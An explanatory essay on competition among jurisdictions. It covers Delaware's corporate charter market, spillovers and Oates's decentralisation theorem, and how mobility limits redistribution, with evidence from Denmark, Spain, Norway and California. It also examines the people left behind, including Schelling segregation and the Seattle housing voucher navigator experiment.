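Delaware is still far ahead in the competition for incorporations. Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* found that new incorporations there rose sharply in 2025, both in number and relative to other states.

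Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor, concluded in *DExit Drivers* that the departures were no serious threat to Delaware. Edwards and Chatman (2026), in *DExit for Dollars*, agree with much of his analysis but think he gives too little weight to companies selling shares to the public for the first time. They consider these companies a better guide to the future than old companies that move, and Delaware's share of them fell from a historical average near 87 per cent to 61.8 per cent in 2025. One year's figures may overstate the change, but if new companies keep choosing other states, Delaware's lead will shrink even if no more companies leave.

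They also stress Delaware's annual tax on companies. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals told its shareholders that it paid $200,000 a year in Delaware and would pay $650 in Nevada. If that saving continued indefinitely, it would be worth about $4 million today at a 5 per cent discount rate. The SMU initiative put the company's market value at $6 million. A company can cut its Delaware tax by reducing the number of shares it is authorised to issue, but it may need those shares to raise money later. Texas taxes companies on the business they do there wherever they incorporate, so a Texas company that chooses Delaware pays both taxes.

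Here competition works as Winter expected, because managers and shareholders both gain from a lower bill. The saving is trivial for a company as large as Dell.

### Taking disputes out of court

Shareholder disputes may soon be settled entirely outside the courts. The SEC has dropped its long-standing opposition to companies requiring investors to take federal securities claims to private arbitration. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, went public in June 2026 as a Texas corporation with bylaws that require arbitration under certain conditions.

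In *Delaware's Newest Dilemma*, Kahan and Rock (2026) expect some states to change their law to allow rules that require investors to arbitrate their claims, because companies want them. Supporters say arbitration would reduce wasteful litigation by ending class actions, in which one case can cover thousands of investors. Opponents reply that a small investor will rarely pursue a claim alone, so managers would have less to fear from breaking the law.

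Arbitration threatens Delaware in particular. A company whose disputes go to arbitrators has less reason to pay for access to the Court of Chancery, and widespread arbitration would lower the barriers that have kept other states out of the market. Arbitrators also usually decide in private, so their decisions give other companies little guidance. Published rulings are close to a public good, and a company that opts for arbitration can still read the rulings from other companies' disputes.

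Kahan and Rock propose that Delaware permit mandatory arbitration but require companies to put it in their charters. Changing the charter requires a shareholder vote, whereas directors can usually change bylaws on their own.

### Whose preferences count?

Of the 16 large companies that left Delaware between January 2024 and June 2025, ten had an owner with at least a third of the votes. The companies' stated reasons included lower legal risk for directors, more predictable rules and lower costs. Delaware's legislators then relaxed the rules on deals with controlling shareholders, and MercadoLibre, a Latin American online retailer, withdrew a plan to leave for Texas. Competition made lawmakers respond quickly, but mostly to the people who could move a company to another state.

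Many ordinary shareholders have supported moves to Texas. At Exxon, which has no controlling owner, 71.3 per cent of the votes favoured the move, although the two main firms that advise investors on voting opposed it (Walter, *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*, 2026). Those investors may have trusted the board or thought the lost rights worth little. However, they could choose only between Texas and New Jersey, and had no way to put Delaware on the ballot. At Dell, where the founder controls most of the votes, the 97 per cent approval is much weaker evidence of what other investors wanted.

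In September 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot. Repeal would leave the matter to states and companies, so states may soon have more to compete over. Investor advocates fear a race to the bottom, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*.

State politics can also change the law after a company has moved. In November 2026 Texans elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa. *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg column published in Newsday, predicts that the insiders who pushed for the state's new company law will lose influence. If Texas strengthens shareholders' rights, directors who dislike the change can propose moving to Nevada, while shareholders unhappy with the present law can only sell their shares.

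## Which shared goods cannot be secured by letting people choose among communities?

Texas company law applies only to companies that choose it, but many public services also affect people who live elsewhere. Suppose the town of Marshfield can spray its marsh against mosquitoes for $10,000 a year. Spraying would be worth $6,000 to its own residents and $8,000 to the residents of Hillside, the next town, where many of the mosquitoes end up. The total benefit of $14,000 exceeds the cost, but Marshfield's voters would pay $10,000 for a benefit worth only $6,000 to them, so their council does not spray.

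Moving does not solve this. If Marshfield did spray, a family that hates mosquitoes could live in Hillside and benefit without paying the tax. On the dark road, a household's address showed how much lighting it wanted because people outside a village got none of its light. When a benefit crosses the town line, an address no longer shows what a household wants, and people can free ride again.

Tiebout assumed there were no spillovers between towns, but conceded that real towns have them. For example, a town is worse off if its neighbour polices badly. He wrote that where such effects are large enough, "some form of integration may be indicated", and gave sheriffs, state police and the FBI as examples. He also thought the harm was smaller where similar suburbs lie side by side, as they do along the Main Line outside Philadelphia. Similarity helps with crime, since neighbours who all want good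 policing will all pay for it, but it would not help with the marsh, because Marshfield's council would ignore Hillside's $8,000 even if the two towns had identical residents.

Tiebout was still wary of mergers. He argued that nobody could justify a metropolitan police force on purely economic grounds if it left one town with less protection than before.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

In his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*, Wallace Oates set out when local provision is better than central provision. His decentralisation theorem has three conditions:

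- The service benefits only people in the town that provides it.
- The central government cannot supply it more cheaply than the towns can.
- The central government would supply the same amount everywhere.

If these conditions hold, letting each town provide the level that is efficient for its own residents is at least as efficient as any uniform level. A town could choose the uniform level itself, so its residents as a group cannot lose by being free to choose another.

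Fischel points out that Oates's theory did not require people to move. Likewise, in the earlier example of a hundred people, two separate towns did better than one merged town before anyone had moved.

The theorem can fail when there are spillovers. Suppose Hillside has a marsh too, and spraying either marsh costs $10,000. The table gives three cases, in thousands of dollars. Each pair of benefits lists the benefit to the town that sprays, then the benefit to its neighbour.

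| Benefit of spraying Marshfield's marsh | Benefit of spraying Hillside's marsh | Net gain if each town decides | Net gain if both towns must do the same | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 + 0 | 4 + 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 + 8 | 4 + 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 + 8 | 4 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Oates proved that local choice is best when there are no spillovers. In the second row, both marshes are worth spraying but neither town will spray, so a uniform rule is better. In the third row, only Marshfield's marsh is worth spraying, and neither local choice nor a uniform rule leads to spraying that marsh alone.

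A central government that could treat the towns differently would get the largest gain in every row, so the theorem depends heavily on the assumption of uniformity. Its defenders say that national officials know too little about local conditions to vary services well, and that voters expect equal treatment. Both are often true, but they are political claims that the theorem assumes.

### A good that everyone shares

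A stable climate is the extreme case, because its benefits reach everyone. Suppose cutting carbon dioxide emissions by one tonne costs $50 and prevents $200 of harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people.

| Who decides | Population | Benefit to its own people from one tonne |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 8 billion | $200 |
| A country | 80 million | $2 |
| A town | 80,000 | A fifth of a cent |

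A country that considers only its own people will not spend $50 on protecting the climate if they gain only $2 from it, and a town has even less reason to. In Tiebout's model, having more communities gives people a closer match to what they want, but dividing the world into more communities makes each one ignore more of the benefit of protecting the climate.

Where people choose to live does not reveal how much they value a stable climate, because every community has the same global climate. Someone who would pay $1,000 a year for a stable climate can live on the same street as someone who would pay nothing. House prices do not reveal its value either, since buyers cannot compare a house that has a stable global climate with one that lacks it. People do leave places that are too hot or that flood. Their moves show what they will pay for a cooler or drier town, but moving does not stop the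 seas from rising.

People who care about emissions could move to the same town and vote for a carbon tax. This would show that they are willing to contribute, but they would bear the whole cost while nearly all the benefit went to people elsewhere, and some of the factories they taxed would leave.

### Why generous towns are hard to sustain

Redistribution is also difficult because it gives the people who pay for it a reason to leave and the people who receive it a reason to come. Sorting works best when each household pays exactly what the town spends to serve it, and a town that charges this way redistributes nothing.

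Suppose a town has 20 rich households that each pay $10,000 a year to support 40 poor households, which receive $5,000 each. Two of the rich households move to a town without the tax, and five poor households arrive. To keep the benefit at $5,000, the town must raise $225,000 from the 18 remaining rich households, so the tax rises to $12,500 and they have more reason to leave. If the town keeps the tax at $10,000 instead, the benefit falls to $4,000.

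The economist George Stigler observed in an informal paper in 1957, a year after Tiebout's article, that taxpayers' mobility undermines a local government's ability to redistribute wealth. According to Fischel, neither Stigler nor his students developed the idea, and no journal article cited the paper until one by Oates in 1968.

This can happen even if the rich households are not selfish. If they want less poverty in the country, they benefit from every town's poverty relief whether or not they pay for it, so relief is a public good. Mark Pauly argued in 1973 that people may care mainly about poor people who live near them. Relief would then be a local public good, and towns with generous residents would offer more of it. But those towns would attract claimants from elsewhere and have to pay for them or turn them away.

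How far a government can redistribute therefore depends on how many people actually move.

### Do people follow benefits?

Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2002 cut welfare benefits by up to half for new immigrants from outside the European Union but not for those from inside it. A later government repealed the cut in 2012, and another restored it in 2015. Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven compared the two groups in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis* (2020) and found that the cut lowered net immigration by about 5,000 people a year, or 3.7 per cent of the affected immigrants already living in Denmark. The repeal reversed the fall almost exactly. Immigrants who came to work or study, whose benefits had not changed, arrived at the same rate as before.

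Agersnap and colleagues estimated that a 1 per cent change in Danish benefits changes net immigration by 1.3 per cent, by affecting where people go. They would not expect the benefits to determine whether someone leaves Afghanistan, but someone who has left may choose Sweden or Germany instead of Denmark.

Adema (2026), in a comment on the study, argues that this is far too high. Agersnap and colleagues measured net immigration by the yearly change in the number of immigrants aged 30 or over, which also rises when someone already in Denmark turns 30. Counting arrivals minus departures instead reduces the shortfall after 2002 from 3,900 people a year to 1,900. Denmark had also taken unusually many Iraqis and Afghans, and far fewer people left those countries after 2001. After accounting for immigrants' countries of origin, Adema finds that a 1 per cent change in benefits changes arrivals by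 0.28 per cent and the number of immigrants living in Denmark by 0.14 per cent. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Adema's estimates are more convincing, because they deal with both problems and because Denmark did not become more popular after it restored higher benefits in 2012. Even these estimates may be too high, since the government tightened its asylum and family rules at the same time as it cut benefits. At his estimate of 0.14, a 10 per cent rise in benefits would raise the number of claimants by about 1.4 per cent. The total cost would rise by 11.5 per cent instead of 10, which a national government can afford.

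Moving between American states is easier, but Agersnap and colleagues report that estimates of how much welfare recipients do so vary greatly.

### Do high earners leave?

Denmark also tried to attract high earners. Foreigners who signed contracts there after June 1991 and earned more than about 99 per cent of Danish workers could pay a flat tax of about 30 per cent for up to three years, instead of an average of about 55 per cent. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2013) compared them with foreigners who earned slightly too little to qualify, and found that the scheme doubled the number of highly paid foreigners in Denmark.

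Suppose 100 foreigners earning €100,000 each would move to Denmark even at a tax rate of 55 per cent, and would pay €5.5 million in tax. If a special rate of 30 per cent brings in 200 instead, they pay €6 million and Denmark gains €0.5 million. But if the additional 100 would otherwise have paid 40 per cent at home, other countries lose €4 million. Each country can have a good reason to offer such a scheme, although together they collect less.

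The response was large partly because the scheme covered a small and unusually mobile group. Kleven and colleagues found that Danes respond much less to tax, so the rate that raises the most revenue from them is much higher. The researchers also expect a weaker response in countries that already have many highly paid foreigners.

Few rich Americans move to another state in any given year. Tax Policy Center's *Do High State Taxes Drive Away Millionaires?* describes a study of 13 years of tax returns, in which Cristobal Young and three co-authors found that about 12,000 of about 500,000 households with incomes of at least $1 million, or 2.4 per cent, moved to another state in a year. Moving a short distance also does not always save tax. *Millionaire Migration and the Taxation of Top Incomes* (Young 2026) lists top rates of 8.97 per cent in New Jersey and 10.5 per cent in New York City.

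The revenue that movers take with them matters more than how many people move. In 2012 California raised its tax rates on high incomes by up to 3 percentage points. Rauh and Shyu (2024), in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, found that an extra 0.8 per cent of the top-bracket tax base left the state the following year. Within two years, taxpayers' responses had cost the state 60.9 per cent of the extra revenue it would otherwise have collected. Departures accounted for 9.5 per cent of that loss, and the rest came from people who stayed but reported less income.

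Massachusetts added a 4 per cent surtax on incomes above $1 million in 2023. That year, the state lost a net $4.2 billion of income to migration, 8 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Massachusetts Loses Billions in Income After Millionaire Tax* (2026). This is weak evidence that the surtax drove people out. Financial Planning's *Massachusetts loses billions after millionaire tax* notes that the state lost more income in 2021, before the surtax. CBPP, a think tank that supports such taxes, reports that the share of higher-income households leaving fell from 1.15 to 0.97 per cent. Tax Policy Center's *“High-Tax to Low-Tax” Headlines Miss The Complexity of Interstate Migration* says that a change in how the tax authorities match returns may also distort comparisons between years.

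Even if the surtax had caused the whole outflow, and the state had taxed every dollar of it at its top rate of 9 per cent, the state would have lost about $380 million a year. The surtax raised $1.3 billion in only part of the 2026 fiscal year. But losses from departures build up, because someone who leaves in 2023 pays nothing in 2024 either.

### Taxes on wealth

A tax on wealth is easier to avoid by moving than a tax on wages, since a rich investor can often keep the same assets after moving. When Spain brought back its wealth tax, every region except Madrid charged it. Rich people moved to Madrid, or at least changed their official residence, so the other regions lost their income tax too. Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano (2025), in *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination*, found that this loss of income tax was six times the direct loss of wealth tax. The Public Policy Institute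 (2025) reports that Madrid's income tax revenue rose by 5 per cent while the other regions lost about 2.5 per cent of theirs.

Leaving a country is harder. In *Taxing top wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2026) studied changes to wealth taxes in Sweden and Denmark and found that raising the top rate by 1 percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent in the long run. Of each extra dollar the tax would otherwise raise, the government loses 22 cents because people move and more than twice as much, 54 cents, because those who stay save less, avoid the tax or evade it. If the two losses add up, it keeps about 24 cents.

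Jakobsen and colleagues also tested whether business owners take jobs with them when they leave. When an owner left Sweden, employment in their businesses fell by 33 per cent. But other Swedish firms took over 45 per cent of the businesses that closed, and most workers lost little. The departures caused by a 1-point tax rise reduced total employment by 0.02 per cent.

The response was sharper in Norway. After the government raised taxes on wealthy households' capital in 2022, the share of affected households leaving each year rose from 0.2 per cent to over 2 per cent, according to Blandhol, who compared them with unaffected households. Revenue from the wealth tax has still grown and is now 0.6 per cent of GDP, according to Reuters' *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes*. Iacono and Smedsvik found that wealth-tax payers made up 10 per cent of Norway's population but only 1.8 to 3.3 per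 cent of emigrants each year from 2015 to 2022.

The risk is greater when a tax falls on very few people. California's Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 a one-time tax of 5 per cent of their net worth. Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, reports that six of the state's 214 billionaires left in time and that they would have owed $27 billion. The measure's sponsors expected it to raise about $100 billion, so under 3 per cent of the billionaires accounted for more than a quarter of that revenue.

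The state would also have lost the income tax of anyone who left. The Legislative Analyst's Office (*Proposition 40*, 2026) expected the wealth tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and to reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. At a 5 per cent discount rate, losing $1 billion a year permanently is equivalent to losing $20 billion today. According to Fortune (2026), the state's billionaires paid $4.1 billion in income tax last year. If all of them had left for good, the equivalent loss would have been $82 billion, less than the sponsors' estimate of what the wealth tax would raise but much more than their critics' estimate. A Hoover Institution paper estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion but that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off.

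The dispute was therefore mostly about how many billionaires would leave permanently. Nobody could have escaped the tax by leaving after 1 January, so further departures would have come mainly from fear of another such tax. Voters rejected the measure in November 2026, with 52.9 per cent against in a partial count reported by Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom, who had warned that it would drive rich residents away, called instead for a federal minimum tax on the very wealthy. A federal tax would be much harder to escape by moving, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

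Together, these studies suggest that countries and large states can redistribute a good deal before departures cancel the gain. They give less reason to think that towns can, because moving out of a generous suburb may add only ten minutes to the drive to the same job, which is much easier than leaving Norway.

### The rules that make moving possible

Sorting itself depends on rules that no town can supply alone. People must be free to leave and to enter, towns must respect one another's borders, and somebody must settle their disputes.

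Each town has reasons to break these rules. Suppose a poor family would be $7,000 a year better off in Hillside, where serving it would cost $2,000 more than it pays in tax. The move would produce a net gain of $5,000 a year, but Hillside would rather keep the family out. It would prefer that every other town accept anyone while it accepts only people whose taxes cover the cost of serving them. If all towns behave this way, families like this one cannot move.

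American states have tried to keep out poor newcomers or limit their benefits. By the 1930s California had made it a crime to bring a poor person into the state, and the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1941. In 1999 the Court struck down another California law that limited new residents' welfare in their first year to what their previous state would have paid. Californians could not decide either question by themselves, because the right to move between states applies nationwide.

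People cannot settle disputes between towns by moving, either. If Marshfield drains its marsh and floods Hillside, each town would prefer its own judges to hear the case, so they need a court that both accept. Such a court could serve a large region, and people could choose between regions, but the regions would need a way to settle disputes with each other. Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher who wanted the state to do very little, allowed for a central authority to settle conflicts between communities.

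These shared rules may be few, and people can agree on them without having a single government for everything else. But they have to decide them together, through a constitution, a treaty or a common legislature, with the usual difficulties of politics.

### Grants and treaties

A central government can correct a spillover without taking over the service. Outsiders receive eight fourteenths of the benefit from spraying Marshfield's marsh, so the central government could pay that share of the cost. Marshfield would then pay about $4,300 for $6,000 in benefits, and its council would spray. The town would still decide how to do the work, and it would pay enough of the cost to have a reason to avoid waste.

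To set the grant correctly, however, the ministry has to know how much Hillside benefits. Marshfield gains by exaggerating the figure, because a larger reported spillover brings a larger grant. Hillside will go along with the exaggeration, since it pays only a small share of the national tax that funds the grant. The preference revelation problem therefore arises again, this time between governments.

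Grants can also support redistribution. If the national government pays for welfare benefits out of national taxes, a town no longer loses money when a poor family arrives, and a rich family can't avoid those taxes by moving to the next town.

The two towns could instead make an agreement. If Hillside paid Marshfield $5,000 a year to spray, Marshfield would gain $1,000 and Hillside $3,000. Agreements become harder to reach with more parties. Suppose the $8,000 of outside benefit were spread over eight towns, each gaining $1,000. Marshfield would need at least $4,000 from them to break even, and each of the eight would prefer that the others pay.

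Treaties between countries have the same difficulty, because no government can force another to sign. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reduced the problem by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Those countries could no longer benefit from the treaty while selling the banned chemicals to its members. A similar rule for carbon dioxide would have to cover most of world trade, since making almost anything releases some.

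Governments sometimes fail to agree even when all of them could gain. Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano calculate that Madrid would collect more total revenue if it accepted a common wealth tax with the other Spanish regions. Madrid's leaders may prefer low taxes for their own sake, or because their voters do.

### Overlapping authorities

In 1961, five years after his famous article, Tiebout returned to spillovers in a paper on metropolitan government with the political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren. The paper, which Fischel says remains influential in political science, defended what they called a polycentric system, in which many independent public bodies serve the same area. Reformers saw the many cities, counties and districts around places like Los Angeles as chaos and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren answered that services differ in the area they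 affect, so a single boundary would suit few of them. For example, a park might serve only a neighbourhood, while air pollution has to be controlled across a whole region.

They also separated deciding on a service from producing it. Lakewood, a new city near Los Angeles, bought most of its services from the county. This arrangement let a small town choose its own level of policing while sharing the cost of a large force. They expected the various bodies to bargain and compete, with courts and higher levels of government available for conflicts those bodies could not resolve.

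Under this arrangement, a district covering both towns could spray the marsh for mosquitoes and charge each town $5,000, leaving both better off. But if spraying were worth $3,000 to Marshfield and $11,000 to Hillside, Marshfield would oppose an equal split, and the two would have to negotiate or vote. A family that thinks the district sprays too much would have to leave both towns to escape it. As a district grows to match a wider spillover, fewer people can avoid its decisions by moving, and nobody could move away from a body large enough to protect the climate. Berry found that overlapping governments also tend to take more revenue.

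In the 1990s the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions", each with a single task, its own taxes and its own elections, so that towns, and in some cases individual households, could leave one and join another without anyone having to move. A family might belong to one jurisdiction for schools and a different one for water, and its neighbours might choose others.

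The proposal suits services that a provider can deny to non-members. A school jurisdiction, for example, can refuse to teach the children of people who have left it. Mosquito control is different because a household that stops paying still benefits from the spraying around it, so every household has a reason to quit. Redistribution fails even faster, because the rich household in the earlier example could now escape the tax by changing its membership instead of moving house.

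Even schools have this problem, because households without children would join a jurisdiction that offers no teaching and charges no tax. Frey and Eichenberger accepted that such services might require compulsory membership and a minimum level that every jurisdiction must provide. Voters would then have to agree on the minimum for everyone, including households that would rather pay nothing.

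## What happens to people who cannot leave?

A guaranteed minimum matters most to people who cannot leave. Some cannot afford to move because they have no savings for a deposit or rely on a grandmother nearby for child care. Others could pay for a move, but the town they prefer has no homes they can afford, or the country they prefer refuses them a visa. Children, prisoners and many people in care do not decide where they live. A loan for a deposit might help a family without savings to move, but it would not help someone who is in prison or has been refused a visa.

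### Two towns where only some people can move

In the earlier example of a hundred people in two towns, sorting eventually removed all dissatisfaction. Now suppose that only the high-demand people can move. The 20 low-demand people in Town B would like to leave but cannot afford to. The table shows what happens when the 10 high-demand people in Town A move to B. It does not include the moving cost of 6 per person.

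| | Number of people | Dissatisfaction of each, before | Dissatisfaction of each, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-demand people who move from A to B | 10 | 10.24 | 1.78 |
| High-demand people already in B | 30 | 2.56 | 1.78 |
| Low-demand people in A | 40 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Low-demand people stuck in B | 20 | 5.76 | 7.11 |
| Total dissatisfaction | 100 | 320 | 213 |

The total falls by a third, but the 20 people stuck in B are worse off than before anyone moved. Their share of the town's residents has dropped from 40 per cent to a third, so they have less influence on its budget, and it now spends 4.67 instead of 4.4. Together they lose 27, while the other 80 people gain 134, or 74 after moving costs. The winners could compensate them and still be better off, but nothing in the model requires them to.

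People who want more public spending can also be left behind. Suppose the ten high-demand people in A want B's schools but cannot afford its houses, while everyone else can move freely. The 20 low-demand people in B then move to A, and A's spending falls from 2.8 to 2.57. Total dissatisfaction drops to 137, but the dissatisfaction of each of the ten rises from 10.24 to 11.76.

The economist Thomas Nechyba, in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Land Policies and Their Outcomes* (2007), compares competition among towns with ordinary markets, which can be efficient and still leave people disturbingly unequal. The concern is sharper with towns because they supply services such as schools. Many people accept that the rich drive better cars but not that poor children have worse schools. Economists call fairness in access to a particular service categorical equity.

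### When competition protects the people who stay

People who cannot move sometimes benefit from those who can. Suppose a town spends $10,000 on each of its 100 households, and a neighbouring town provides the same services for $8,000. Only 40 of the households can leave. If the town has to charge everyone the same tax, it must find savings and cut the tax to $8,000 to keep those 40, so the other 60 pay less too.

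If the town can charge different people different amounts, it has an easier option than cutting its costs. It can charge the 40 mobile households $8,000 each and collect the remaining $680,000 from the 60 who cannot leave, at about $11,300 each. Denmark's special tax rate for highly paid foreigners was such an offer, and so are many tax credits for companies. Whether competition helps or harms people who cannot leave therefore depends a good deal on whether the law requires governments to treat residents alike.

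Competition among jurisdictions does least for people who live apart from everyone else, such as prisoners. A prison governor loses no inmates by serving bad food, and a town doesn't attract residents by having a well-run prison. The American census counts prisoners as residents of the place where they are imprisoned, so a district can gain representation from people who, in nearly every state, cannot vote.

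Relatives can sometimes move a person who cannot leave unaided. A daughter can take her father out of a bad nursing home if she visits often enough to notice and another home has a free bed. Children rely on their parents in the same way, and parents may move for reasons that have nothing to do with the children. Residents with no relative to act for them depend on inspectors and courts, and therefore on other people's votes.

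### What the cost of moving means

John Kennan and James Walker estimated the cost of moving between American states in *The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions* (2011). They followed young white men who had finished high school but had not gone to college, and compared the wages these men could expect in each state with the moves they made. Many stayed put although they could have earned more elsewhere for decades. Kennan and Walker's model accounts for this with a moving cost of about $312,000 for the average mover, in 2010 dollars.

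The figure covers everything a person gives up by leaving, not just removal fees. It also describes a move to an arbitrary place at an arbitrary time, whereas people usually wait until they have a reason to go, such as a divorce or a sick parent. When Kennan and Walker included those reasons, the moves the men actually made had a negative cost, equivalent to a gain of about $80,000.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a moving cost of $312,000 is equivalent to $15,600 a year. A state could make a man who faced the full cost worse off by almost that much every year before that alone would make him leave. If it raised taxes on people like him by $2,000, it would lose mainly those who were already close to leaving. This fits the evidence on high earners, few of whom leave when their taxes rise.

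The estimate is for one group of men moving between states, and moving to the next suburb costs far less. It also depends on the model. Anything the model leaves out that keeps people in place, such as never hearing about a job, counts as a moving cost. Economists who instead asked Americans about hypothetical moves put the average non-financial cost at more than a year's income.

Kennan and Walker's method cannot distinguish people who are attached to a place from people who are trapped there, because it infers the cost of moving from the moves people make. A woman who stays to be near her sister and a woman who cannot save a deposit both appear to face a high moving cost, although the first does not want help moving. The survey was better suited to distinguishing them because respondents reported whether they were mobile, stuck or rooted, and it separately measured how much they valued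 living near family.

### Sorting by neighbours

In the two-town example, people cared only about what their town spent. Real households also care who their neighbours are, and every family that moves changes both the neighbourhood it leaves and the one it joins.

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling showed how far sorting can go by placing 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. He counted each symbol as content if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind, and at first 26 were discontented. He moved each of these in turn to the nearest spot where it would be content. Some moves made other symbols discontented, so he moved those too. After two rounds all were content, and the line had become six solid blocks of about 12 symbols each. More than four fifths of neighbours were now of the same kind.

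Nobody in Schelling's model had asked for segregation. Strictly alternating the two groups, stars and zeros, would also have satisfied everyone, but uncoordinated moves did not produce that pattern. Afterwards, 30 of the 70 had no neighbours of the other kind, so they could no longer have a mixed neighbourhood even if they would have liked one in which they were not outnumbered. Schelling got similar results with coins on squared paper.

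Schelling's result weakens the idea that moving reveals what people want. Someone who saw the six blocks would conclude that stars and zeros dislike each other, although each was willing to live in an evenly mixed neighbourhood. The blocks also tend to last, since the first star to settle among zeros would be alone there. When Schelling limited how far anyone could travel, people formed more and smaller blocks and still got the neighbours they wanted, so in his model easier movement produced more separation.

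Schelling did not present his model as a history of American segregation. He set aside organised exclusion and income differences, and wrote that individual choice might rank only third, behind them. According to *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of notes by an admirer of the model, it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America arose. The historical record supports that judgement. Property deeds barred black buyers from whole districts, and the federal government refused to insure mortgages in black neighbourhoods. The model is more useful for explaining why separation can persist after such rules have ended.

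Bayer, Ferreira and McMillan (2004), in *Tiebout Sorting, Social Multipliers and the Demand for School Quality*, modelled where households choose to live and estimated how much neighbours matter. When a school improves, some parents move in for the teaching. These parents tend to be better educated, which attracts other households that want educated neighbours, and these in turn attract more. With these later moves included, the estimated effect of school quality on separation by education was four times the direct effect, and the effect on separation by income was twice the direct effect. A family that cannot follow therefore misses out on the better school, and its children also lose classmates who move away.

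In a 2012 paper, Bayer and McMillan examined what limits this process by lowering the cost of commuting in simulations of the San Francisco Bay Area. Separation by race and education rose markedly, and separation by income rose less. Cheaper commuting lets people live among others like themselves, rather than near their jobs among neighbours they might not have picked. Rhode and Strumpf found that American towns mostly grew more alike as travel became cheaper, but many other things changed over the long period they studied, whereas the simulation changes only commuting. The two studies agree about race, the one respect in which the towns around Boston grew further apart.

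### Who can afford to get in

A family that is free to move may still be unable to live where it prefers. De Silva and colleagues found that poorer movers tend to end up in more polluted counties, and zoning rules narrow their choice further. Suppose a half-acre plot in a suburb costs $400,000. If a builder could put four small houses on it for $200,000 each, a family could buy one for $300,000, including its share of the land. If the suburb allows only one house per half acre, and that house costs $250,000 to build, the cheapest home there costs $650,000. Hamilton proposed that this kind of rule can also stop newcomers from paying less in taxes than they cost the town. The rule can therefore be efficient for the same reason it is unfair, which is that it keeps out families who cannot afford an expensive home.

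Exclusion matters most for children. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records to compare the adult household incomes of people who grew up in low-income families in different Seattle-area neighbourhoods. The average was under $27,000 for those from the least promising neighbourhoods and over $51,000 for those from the most promising.

Families who live in different places also differ in other ways, so the gap does not show how much the place itself matters. An American experiment in the 1990s, Moving to Opportunity, gives better evidence because it offered housing vouchers by lottery. Some families could use theirs only in low-poverty areas. Chetty, Hendren and Katz found in 2016 that children who moved with these vouchers before the age of 13 earned about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than children whose families got no voucher. Those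 who moved as teenagers gained nothing. Where people live as children, before they are old enough to choose, can therefore affect their incomes as adults.

### Helping families to move

American housing vouchers pay the difference between a private rent and 30 to 40 per cent of a family's income. The federal government spends $20 billion a year on them, yet most of the 2.2 million families with vouchers live in poor areas with few opportunities, according to Teachers College, Columbia University (2019). They might prefer those areas, perhaps to be near relatives, or something might be stopping them from moving.

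Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations with 712 families in Seattle and the surrounding county who had a child under 15 and had just received a voucher. Every family in the first phase got the usual briefing, and half also got help from staff called navigators, who spent about six hours with each family. The navigators explained which areas had good records for children, helped with applications and bad credit histories, approached landlords, and paid some deposits and fees. Landlords could also claim for damage from an insurance fund. The help cost $2,670 per family, not counting the higher rents the vouchers then had to cover.

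Fifteen per cent of the families given the usual briefing moved to high-opportunity areas, compared with 53 per cent of those given the extra help. Three years later the figures were 22 and 59 per cent, so few families regretted the move enough to go back.

A second phase separated the kinds of help:

| What families received | Increase in the share moving to high-opportunity areas |
|---|---|
| Information and money for deposits and fees | 8.9 percentage points |
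| The same, with limited help in the search | 13.8 percentage points |
| The full programme | 40.8 percentage points |

Information and money alone had an effect too small to distinguish from chance, although the money was worth nearly a month's income to a typical family. Interviews suggested that the families had little time to search and that earlier failures had convinced them they could not move to high-opportunity areas. A navigator could help by telephoning landlords, and nearly half of the families who moved to these areas found their homes through such a referral.

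Tiebout's model treats where a household lives as evidence of what it wants. By that rule, 85 per cent of the families who received the usual briefing preferred other neighbourhoods. The rule would have been wrong about 38 or so in every hundred families, who would have moved if someone had helped them search.

Bergman and colleagues estimate that a child whose family makes such a move at birth, and who stays, will have a lifetime household income $212,000 (about 8 per cent) higher. They warn that the estimate assumes neighbourhoods will have the same effects when many more voucher families live there. The programme also reaches only people who already have a voucher, and Route Fifty's *An Experimental Housing Assistance Program Produces a Striking Result* (2019) reports that a typical family had waited about 18 months for one. The programme doesn't build any homes, so in a suburb that allows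 no new ones, each family it helps takes a home that another family could have lived in.

### More homes, fairer budgets and open borders

Relaxing zoning deals with that shortage directly. In 2016 Auckland allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land. The economist Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy compared its rents with those in a group of other New Zealand cities whose combined rents had followed the same path before the change. He estimated that six years later, rents for three-bedroom homes were 26 to 33 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. The figure depends on how closely those cities' rents match what Auckland's would have been without the change, but half that reduction would still be large for a poor tenant.

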